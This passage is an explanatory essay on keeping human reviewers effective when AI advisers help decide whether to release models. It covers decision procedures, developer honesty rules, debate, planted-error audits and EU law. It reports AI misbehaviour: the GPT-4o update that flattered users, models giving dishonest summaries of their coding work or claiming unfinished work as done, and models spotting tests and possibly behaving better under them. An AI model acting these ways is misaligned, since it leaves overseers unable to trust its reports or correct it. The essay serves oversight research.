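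The tie-breaking procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But these are the cases where an expert's time is most useful, so the most accurate people could break the ties while others make the first judgements. The least accurate third of people did 17 points better with a highly accurate tie-breaker than with AI advice.

Nobody in these datasets was using the procedure. In a real company, someone who knows that an AI system and perhaps a colleague will also judge the case may put in less effort. But some outside evidence supports combining separate judgements. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which combining the ratings of one trained face examiner and an algorithm gave perfect accuracy. The average loss in the 2024 meta-analysis therefore reflects how people and AI were working together, and doesn't mean that every combination performs worse.

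### When no separate judgement is possible

Independent aggregation requires someone who can answer the question without the adviser. If the question is too technical for them, they will be guessing. Berger and colleagues' procedure did worse than AI advice with explanations in 3 of 16 comparisons, all of them about detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time. With two people at that level, the break-even limit is 52%, so almost any useful adviser would be more accurate without them.

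The material may also be too long for a reviewer to judge independently, as with tens of thousands of transcripts. A reviewer who reads the adviser's summary instead will appear to judge independently while relying on the adviser. If the summary leaves out the leak, the reviewer and the tie-breaker may both vote for release, and their agreement adds almost no evidence because all their information came from the adviser.

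The reviewer can still judge some parts of the decision separately. For example, they could take 10 of the 40 findings from the raw log and rate how serious each one is before seeing the adviser's ratings. If the two sets of ratings differ, the summary needs a closer look. If they match, that is modest evidence that the other 30 ratings are sound, but only if the reviewer chose the 10 without the adviser's help.

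Before reading anything the adviser has written, the reviewer can also decide how much risk to strangers is acceptable. Deciding this takes less technical knowledge than judging the tests, and it is the part of the decision where a persuasive report could do harm that a second adviser might not detect.

### Ranking the procedures

Independent aggregation has the strongest evidence for improving accuracy, because it beat ordinary advice in 10 datasets from different fields. Cognitive forcing has the strongest evidence for helping people resist wrong advice, but it did not improve overall accuracy. The table ranks the procedures by how well the experiments support them. The last column is mostly a judgement based on how each procedure works, since these experiments did not compare the procedures with and without a deadline.

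| Procedure | Why it ranks here | Likely result under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent aggregation | Consistent gains, but no live trial | Survives if people judge at the same time as the AI, though ties cause delays |
| Cognitive forcing | Clear effect on over-reliance, with mixed later reports | Fails, because people guess in order to move on |
| Signals about where to look | One large experiment, in chess | Fails, because people have no time to look |
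| Advice on request or on disagreement | Careful experiments, but no significant overall gain | Fails if people ask immediately or give a careless first answer |
| Warnings | Results that varied between experiments | Takes no time, but already weak without a deadline |
| Explanations | No reliable benefit, except perhaps where checking is easy | Fails if people read the explanation and skip the evidence |
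| Abstention | No test with wrong advice | Fails if the person has no time to decide alone |

Poulidis and colleagues advise giving people a recommended action when speed is critical and the AI is reliable, because attention signals take time and effort. That makes sense for avoiding a mid-air collision, but less so for a release, where the deadline is often the company's own choice and the reviewer can ask for another two weeks.

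If the deadline can't move, the reviewer's best protection is work they did before the decision became urgent. If they list on Monday the results that would stop the release, they can still use that list on Friday afternoon, when there is no time to form a fresh opinion.

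## How the AI adviser should behave

Decision procedures limit the damage a bad adviser can do. Developers can also try to train a better adviser, which would leave the reviewer with less to guard against. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should treat the people they advise. Both documents describe goals, and OpenAI calls its document a target to train towards, not a claim that its models already behave this way.

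### What developers ask for

Anthropic wants Claude to be more honest than most people. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith rule out even white lies, such as claiming to love a gift you dislike. Claude should express only as much confidence as the evidence supports. It should not create false impressions through false statements or through true ones with misleading emphasis. It should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant.

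Claude should also protect people's ability to reason for themselves. Askell and Carlsmith still accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. They compare healthy trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is appropriate if the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it became unreliable. A reviewer who never checks the adviser's reports fails the second condition, even if every report is right.

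The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. Its rule against flattery is that the facts in an answer should not change with the opinion of the person asking. The model should be a "firm sounding board", not a "sponge that doles out praise". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That would cover the reviewer who writes that the leak was a test fault and asks the adviser to confirm it.

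The two companies differ on some points that matter for oversight.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can a business that builds on the model tell it to lie to users? | No, if the false information could deceive them, though the model can use a persona and decline to answer | Yes, by explicit instruction, though misleading people may breach OpenAI's usage policies |
| Must the model volunteer important information? | It has a weak duty to, which other considerations can outweigh | Yes by default, because deliberately withholding it counts as lying |
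| Does the model take sides on moral questions? | It should give its honest view of hard dilemmas, but not of contested political issues | Usually not, except on clear violations of human rights |

In one example that OpenAI's document approves of, a GPT-4 chatbot called Fred follows its developer's instructions and tells a user it isn't sure whether it runs on GPT-4. Claude may decline to confirm which model a product uses, but it must never directly deny being Claude.

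Suppose the product team, which gives the reviewer's adviser its instructions, tells it not to mention data leaks. Under Anthropic's rules, the adviser could decline to discuss leaks, because a business may have reasons to keep information from users. But the rules forbid creating a false impression, no matter who asks for it, so the adviser could not recommend release in a report that left out the leak. OpenAI's rule on omissions is stricter, but the product team can switch it off, and the reviewer might never find out. Reviewers should therefore ask to see the adviser's instructions, whichever model it uses.

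### Training, and the GPT-4o update

Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution in training to create example data and to rank responses. Ranking means comparing several answers to the same request and training the model to give more answers like the better ones. Training on human ratings also does this, but uses the raters' preferences as the standard.

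In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". By OpenAI's account, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal limiting sycophancy. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy to check their impression, and it released the update anyway.

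The testers were overseers whose independent judgement was right, but the company gave more weight to measurements of user approval. Those measurements were unlikely to reveal the problem, because users who enjoy flattery will say they like the model. The company withdrew only that update, and GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

### Tests and their results

OpenAI's rule on flattery suggests a test. A tester asks each factual question twice, once claiming to believe the right answer and once a wrong one, and counts how often the model's answer changes. Testers can also object to a correct answer to see whether the model changes it, or ask the model to assess poor work.

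Testers have to look for undeserved criticism as well as undeserved agreement, because an overly negative adviser could make a sound release look dangerous. A test that counts only undeserved agreement would give a perfect score to a model that disagreed with everyone. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

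Testers measure manipulation either by counting manipulative tactics or by measuring how far people change their minds, and the Google DeepMind experiments showed that these measures can give conflicting results. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's automated audit covers several related failures, including omitting important information, failing to disclose bad behaviour, deceiving users and encouraging delusions.

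Checks on honest reporting compare what a model did with its account of it, and results have improved a lot. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were still dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also claimed much less often to have finished work that it hadn't done.

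Developers test how a model responds to delusion by giving it messages from users who seem psychotic, manic or too attached to it. A good reply acknowledges the person's feelings without confirming the false belief. OpenAI has another model grade the replies on whether they break company policy. After working with more than 170 mental health experts, the company estimated in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that it had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because these experts often disagreed.

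Newer models don't improve on every test. Anthropic reports mixed results for Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on its standard safety tests, which include user wellbeing. Independent audits would help, and *SpecEval* (2025) proposes a way to check models against their developers' own rules. Some of those rules are much easier to test than others. An auditor can easily tell whether a model praised an extremist group, but would find it harder to judge whether it showed the right amount of empathy.

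Models can also increasingly tell when they are being tested. Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested in its written reasoning significantly more often than earlier models did, and its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. In September 2026 OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Low rates of sycophancy or dishonesty in tests are therefore a reason to trust an adviser more, but not to stop checking its reports against the log.

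### Two advisers in a debate

Better training still leaves the reviewer dependent on one adviser's choice of facts. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each side benefits from pointing out the other's mistakes and omissions. An adviser that left out the data leak would probably lose to an opponent that quoted the log entry, and the reviewer would only have to check that entry. Debaters can argue for an assigned side without being dishonest. Under Anthropic's rules, a statement isn't a lie when everyone knows that the speaker isn't giving its own view.

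Debate has helped human judges in some experiments. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about long stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judges could see only short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% when a single person argued for one answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on similar questions, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

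But the single adviser in the 2023 experiment argued for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always believed it would have scored 50%. Real advisers are usually right much more often. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of debate with a more accurate adviser. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them chat with GPT-3.5. Half the participants also saw an argument the model had written for each answer.

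| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People who could chat with the model | 69% |
| People who could chat with the model and saw both arguments | 73% |

People who saw both arguments did no better than if they had accepted the model's answers. But the two sides never replied to each other, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates, where a rebuttal might expose a false claim.

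In a larger experiment, 106 freelancers spent several weeks answering 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online. Half also received research questions from the model to help them check its claims, but this gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer who reads the recommendation first may likewise search the log for support and find it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the ideal judge of a debate would start neutral and not know which side the untrusted model favours.

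Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model longer were right less often. Harder questions could explain this, but Recchia's team suspects that many people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted whatever the model told them.

That strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions, and a model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. The person alone would get about 70 right by guessing the rest, the model would get 75, and together they would get 85. But the person wouldn't have caught any of the model's 15 mistakes on the 60 questions they couldn't answer. If the model's accuracy rose to 99%, working together would raise the score only from 99 to 99.4. An experiment on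 debate should therefore show that judges can catch mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

Even a well-designed debate fails if the truth is harder to defend than a falsehood. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a case in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so long and complicated that the other debater knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot, so neither mentions the leak. And a debate can make weak evidence look as strong as the evidence against it, because the reviewer hears a capable case for each side even when the log clearly supports one.

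Debate seems most useful for questions that come down to a fact the reviewer can check, such as whether a test read the wrong file. It helps less with questions such as how much risk to strangers is acceptable, because each side would have a reason to look for whatever argument most sways the reviewer.

### An adviser with no stake in the answer

LawZero, a non-profit organisation led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to remove the adviser's reason to persuade anyone. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, traces dishonesty to two features of current training. Models first learn to imitate text by people, who have goals of their own. Developers then reward answers for their effect on the people rating them. Both can produce a system that tries to influence its users, even if nobody intended this.

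Their alternative is a system that only predicts. It receives a statement, such as "the leak was real", and gives the probability that it is true. Training corrects inconsistencies between its probabilities. For example, a system that gave 70% to "the leak was real" and 50% to "the leak was not real" would have to change at least one number. Training aims to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give, based on all the evidence the system has.

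The other half of the proposal is that the effects of the system's answers must not influence its training. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariant* training. Training is then no more likely to reinforce an answer that pleases the reviewer than one that annoys them, so it doesn't encourage the system to develop a preference about what the reviewer does. The system can still predict how people will react, but it doesn't choose answers to get a particular reaction.

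Rewarding accuracy alone wouldn't achieve this. Suppose staff ask the system how likely Friday's launch is to go ahead, and act on the answer. If it predicts 90%, they prepare, and launches go ahead 90% of the time. If it predicts 50%, they hold back, and launches go ahead half the time. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Training the system on the accuracy of its past predictions would therefore teach it to predict 90%, which would cause more launches. Consequence-invariant training removes that incentive, but it doesn't determine which of the two calibrated answers the system should give.

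The argument for honesty depends on several assumptions. Training must bring the system's probabilities close enough to the ideal ones, including on questions unlike any in the training data. The system must also distinguish "an engineer wrote that the test was faulty" from "the test was faulty", because its data consist largely of what people have written. And the developers must keep the consequences of the system's answers from influencing any stage of development, including the choice between trained versions. If the product team tried five versions and kept the one whose answers led to the most releases, it would be selecting for persuasion again.

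A disinterested predictor only estimates probabilities, so something else would have to write a sixty-page report. In LawZero's design, ordinary code that people can inspect decides what to do with the predictions, and the predictor acts as a check on that code. Whoever controls the code could still choose which questions to ask the predictor. A report could give accurate probabilities for 39 harmless findings and omit the leak because nobody asked about it. The reviewer should put some questions to the predictor directly, such as whether the log contains anything that would have changed their mind.

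### When a true argument is too persuasive

Suppose an honest adviser concludes that the reviewer should refuse the release. It also knows that the true argument most likely to change the reviewer's mind is the story of a woman whose violent former partner found her address through a similar leak. Withholding the story would be paternalistic, because it would treat the reviewer as unable to handle relevant information. But if the adviser keeps pressing until the reviewer gives in, the decision may be right but not reflect the reviewer's own judgement.

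OpenAI has changed its rules on whether models may persuade people. In 2024 the default rules in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". A commentator objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that if information changes someone's mind, "that is a feature". Someone suggested in reply that models should favour supporting people's decisions over persuading them, and say openly when they are trying to persuade. This seems a better rule than the original, since an adviser that never changed anyone's mind would be useless. The October 2025 rules let a model argue for most positions on request, but not tailor political persuasion to a particular person.

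Those rules still lean towards leaving personal decisions to the user. When someone asks whether to break up with a partner, OpenAI's preferred reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". This is sensible for a relationship, but a reviewer who asks whether to release a model needs a recommendation and the reasons for it.

An AI adviser should not press its advice as hard as it can, because pressure works equally well whether the adviser is reliable or biased, and the reviewer may not know which kind they have. Pressure from an adviser that is nearly always right would make decisions more accurate, since a reviewer who overrides it will usually be wrong. But an adviser that training has biased towards release may be wrong about the results that should stop a release.

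An adviser's recommendation also combines facts with values, and the adviser has much less reason to press its view on the values. If an adviser thinks there is a 90% chance that the leak was only a test fault, the right decision still depends on how the reviewer weighs the possible harms. A reviewer who considers a bad release 100 times as harmful as a needless delay should release only if that chance is above 99%. For one who considers it five times as harmful, the threshold is about 83%. On the same evidence, the first reviewer should delay and the second should release. An adviser that pushes either of them towards its own answer is replacing their values with its own.

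So the adviser should state the fact clearly, even if the reviewer doesn't want to hear it. It should report the leak on the first page, give the 90% estimate with the evidence for it, and correct the reviewer if they misread the log. It can then show how the decision depends on how harmful a bad release would be, and ask the reviewer to judge that. If the reviewer approves the release anyway, the adviser can record its disagreement, and it should refuse to write release notes that call the leak a proven test fault.

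The story about the woman is harder to classify. It is emotional, but it is also evidence of how much harm a leak can do, and a reviewer who has only seen leaks as lines in a log may underestimate that harm. Askell and Carlsmith treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects them to be upset if they found out. An adviser could comfortably admit to choosing the story because it was typical of such leaks, but it would be harder to admit to choosing it from 1,000 true stories because this reviewer was least able to resist it.

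The test is useful against deliberate manipulation, but it would miss a bias that came from training and that the adviser doesn't represent as a strategy. It also can't show whether the reviewer has changed their mind for good reasons. But a reviewer might write down before reading the story that a bad release is five times as harmful as a delay, and afterwards think it is 100 times as harmful. They can then at least wait a day, compare the two numbers, and ask a colleague who hasn't read the story which one seems reasonable.

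## Protecting overseers through staffing, training and law

A reviewer can ask a colleague for a second opinion only if the company employs someone with the time, access and independence to give one. Employers and lawmakers decide whether such a colleague is available, how long overseers work, how they train and whether anyone listens when they refuse. Most of the evidence on these protections comes from other industries, especially airport security.

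### A second reviewer with separate evidence

A second reviewer helps most if they have seen neither the first reviewer's verdict nor the same AI summary. Suppose the summary leaves out any given serious finding half the time, and a reviewer notices 80% of the serious findings in whatever they read. One reviewer working from the summary would catch 40% of all serious findings. How much a second reviewer adds depends on what they read.

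| What the second reviewer reads | Serious findings caught by at least one reviewer |
|---|---|
| The same summary | 48% |
| A separate summary with unrelated omissions | 64% |
| The full log | 88% |

A company therefore gains very little by paying for a second reviewer if it gives them the same summary as the first. The figures also overstate the benefit of a second reviewer, because they assume that the two people overlook different things. Two summaries from related models would probably share some omissions too.

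Evidence from other kinds of checking is mixed on whether a second checker helps. Hospitals sometimes have two people examine the same scan, a practice called double reading. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which one did not. It adds that the cost may be prohibitive. There are probably too many code changes to give each a second full review, but a company releases few enough models to do so for every release.

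### Time, rest and company

Reviewers need enough time to find a reason to refuse. If tracing one finding through the log takes 15 minutes, tracing all 40 findings takes ten hours. A reviewer with four hours can trace 16, and if they pick at random, they have about a 15% chance of reaching both serious findings. Reviewers also need authority, so that a refusal stands unless a named senior person overrules it in writing. At the software company He and colleagues studied, the target was measured in merged changes, so refusing a change made the target harder to meet.

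Attention declines during long sessions. In a study of airport screeners under heavy workload, described by the Swiss security research centre CASRA (2018), the share of prohibited items they detected fell by 2% after ten minutes, then declined at an increasing rate. Breaks help people recover. European aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. That limit would make little sense for test logs, since a reviewer may need that long to understand one transcript. A company would have to find its own limit by measuring when its reviewers start to miss things.

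*Rotation* means replacing overseers before they get too used to an adviser or too close to a product team. For a similar reason, American law requires the lead partner auditing a listed company to step aside after five years. A new reviewer hasn't spent a year reading advice that dismisses some type of failure as noise, but they also know less about the system, so the old and new reviewers should overlap for a while. The case for rotating AI overseers rests on the analogy with auditing, which seems reasonable but isn't strong evidence.

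Colleagues outside the project can help because they aren't working to the same deadline or taking advice from the same AI. They may also notice that a reviewer has stopped sleeping or become certain of something odd. Confidentiality agreements can prevent reviewers from talking to these colleagues, so a company should clear a few of them in advance to discuss the project. Otherwise a worried reviewer has to choose between breaking the agreement and talking only to the AI.

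Some overseers also need protection from the material they read, which can cause lasting distress. In its 2020 settlement with content moderators, Facebook agreed to provide weekly coaching from mental health professionals, and tools that mute audio and show videos in black and white. A transcript viewer could similarly hide graphic passages until the overseer needs them. Counsellors should not report to the overseer's manager, because an overseer who fears losing access to the work will keep quiet about their distress.

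Overseers need regular practice without AI to stay able to read raw logs. In 2013, American aviation regulators similarly encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Practice helps most when someone scores it, which requires logs with known errors.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports use *threat image projection*, in which software occasionally adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag while a screener checks real baggage. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe how messages then tell screeners that they have found a planted threat, or that they missed one by not responding in time. A third message appears if they raise an alarm when the software has planted nothing, which means that whatever they saw is really in the bag.

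The system is meant to counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets, the *low-prevalence effect*, which Wolfe and colleagues measured in 2005. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is there. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that real threats are too rare to give screeners useful feedback, so the planted ones provide it. Airports also use the results to assess staff. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to retrain.

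Becker and colleagues tested the principle on students searching for letters. In one of their four experiments, 81 people looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary images. In one part, the researchers added 50 images that all contained a target letter, and 80% of these contained the same one. The table shows how often people found the letters in the ordinary images.

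| Letter | Nothing planted | With planted images |
|---|---|---|
| In 80% of planted images | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| In 20% of planted images | 66.9% | 69.9% |
| Both letters together | 68.7% | 74.4% |

Planting images that contained targets cut misses by about a fifth, and false alarms stayed below 2%. It helped whether or not people learned how they had done on the planted images, so most of the benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common.

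The benefit was specific to what the researchers planted. The small gain for the less common letter was not statistically significant. In another experiment, people who saw only one of the two letters in the planted images got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted most often, which may explain why the benefit was specific.

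A quarter of the images these students saw in the planted part were fake, which doubled the share containing a target from 20% to 40%. Real threats in baggage are far rarer than that, and no airport could practically make a quarter of its bags into tests. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But American performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how large the effect is in practice.

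Planted threats can also look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners examined images from a large European airport. In about one planted image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, and screeners found these threats more easily. Staff at that airport missed 11.7% of planted threats, and the researchers estimate they would have missed 12.8% if every image had looked natural.

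The distortion is small, but screeners who learn to spot odd angles may do well on the tests while missing real bombs. Obvious fakes, including ones that seemed to pass through solid objects, were more common among loose items in a tray (about 45%) than in bags (about 7%). Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore recommend planting threats in moderately cluttered bags, where they are also harder to find.

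### Planting errors in AI review

To use this method on AI work, a company should plant the error in the raw log before the adviser reads it. An error planted only in the finished report would test the reviewer, but not whether the adviser summarises the log faithfully. Someone outside the product team could add a realistic record of a data leak to the log and keep a sealed note of where it is. The adviser fails if its report omits the leak, and the reviewer fails if the report includes it but they approve the release without mentioning it.

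The company has to disclose the planted error after the reviewer gives a verdict and before anyone acts on that verdict, so that no real decision depends on an invented leak. The reviewer should then check the log again, because someone who finds one leak may stop searching and miss a real one.

Raising the error rate even modestly requires many planted cases. If 10 of every 1,000 code changes contain a serious fault, a company would have to plant about 42 more faulty changes to raise the rate to 5%, and about 320 to reach 25%, the share of fake images in the student study. This may be feasible for code changes or transcripts, which arrive in thousands. There are too few release reports for this, so the company would have to plant errors among the findings behind each report.

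Planted errors also let a company estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors and have found 7 real ones, there were probably about 10 real ones, so about 3 got through. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. The estimate of missed errors will be too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, as they were at the airport. Measuring one reviewer's catch rate precisely also takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

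Some side effects of planting errors are likely to be worse in AI oversight than at airports. Data leaks, faked test results and sabotaged code differ from each other more than the letters T and O do, so planting one kind may not help reviewers catch the others, and nobody can plant a kind of failure they haven't thought of. False alarms may rise, because suspicious log entries are much harder to recognise than letters. If the adviser is very accurate, even a few extra wrong rejections can outweigh the errors caught. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, so an adviser may report planted errors more faithfully than real ones. A reviewer who finds a real leak may also assume it is a test, so the company should require the same response to every leak until someone opens the sealed note.

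### What Article 14 requires

European law already requires some of these protections, at least on paper. The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of this tendency to rely on it too much.

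The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so a second reviewer can consult them as well as a summary.

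Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do some of the worst harm.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

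| System | New date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030. The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff, so companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it. Article 14 probably wouldn't help the reviewer with the sixty-page report, because advising a company on whether to release a model isn't a listed high-risk use.

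Even where Article 14 applies, making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a warning about AI error had almost no effect while people could see the AI's advice. The duty to raise awareness also falls on the provider, but much of the bias depends on deadlines and workloads that the deployer sets. Deployers may comply with Article 26 in name only. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it meets the requirement.

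### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people can't do what most of these policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and moves the blame from the agency that chose the algorithm to the employee who failed to catch its mistake.

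Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and evidence.

Later writers have mostly accepted that overseers are unreliable and tried to specify what would make them more reliable. Johann Laux argued in 2023 that oversight should be designed around distrust of overseers, with limited terms of office, collective decisions and outside review. In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues listed four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer needs the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and intentions that suit the role. A tired reviewer working from the product team's summary may have the power and the right intentions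 but lack the facts and the self-control.

Green's objection seems right about oversight that nobody has tested. It is weaker against a company that plants errors in the AI's advice, publishes how many its reviewers catch, and stops using a system when they catch too few. Such a company would have the kind of evidence he asks for, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to collect it.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

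If overseers do badly even with this support, some people conclude that AI should decide instead. In November 2026 this became a public quarrel between AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They usually give the example of self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once cars drive more safely than they do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that "life-critical" decisions were ones "we really want to turn over". He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they decide worse.

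Leaders of rival companies objected, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. Elon Musk repeated his view that people will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI.

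Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). All of these executives sell increasingly autonomous AI, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

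Amodei's distinction is useful, but approving a new model doesn't fit neatly on either side of it. Approval is a task with a beginning and an end, but it also determines what later AI systems can do to everyone else. Amodei says companies may need to slow down or stop in some cases, such as when AI develops more AI without adequate human supervision.

The comparison with cars also doesn't explain how people would know that the AI decides better. Cars drive millions of miles and crash often enough for people to measure their safety. A company approves only a few models a year, never learns whether its refusals were right, and may not survive its worst mistake. The argument for letting AI decide is therefore strongest for frequent decisions with visible results, and much weaker for a reviewer's decisions about which models to approve.

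People can also lose control without deciding to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A company whose reviewers approve every report would already be partly in that position.

On 30 November the British government published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which sets out Andy Burnham's principle that people must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, under which people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts could check their work, and AI would serve the public good. The UK's AI Security Institute is preparing international standards for discussion. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace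 human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The government has not yet set out who would detect problems and step in, or what training, time and authority they would have.
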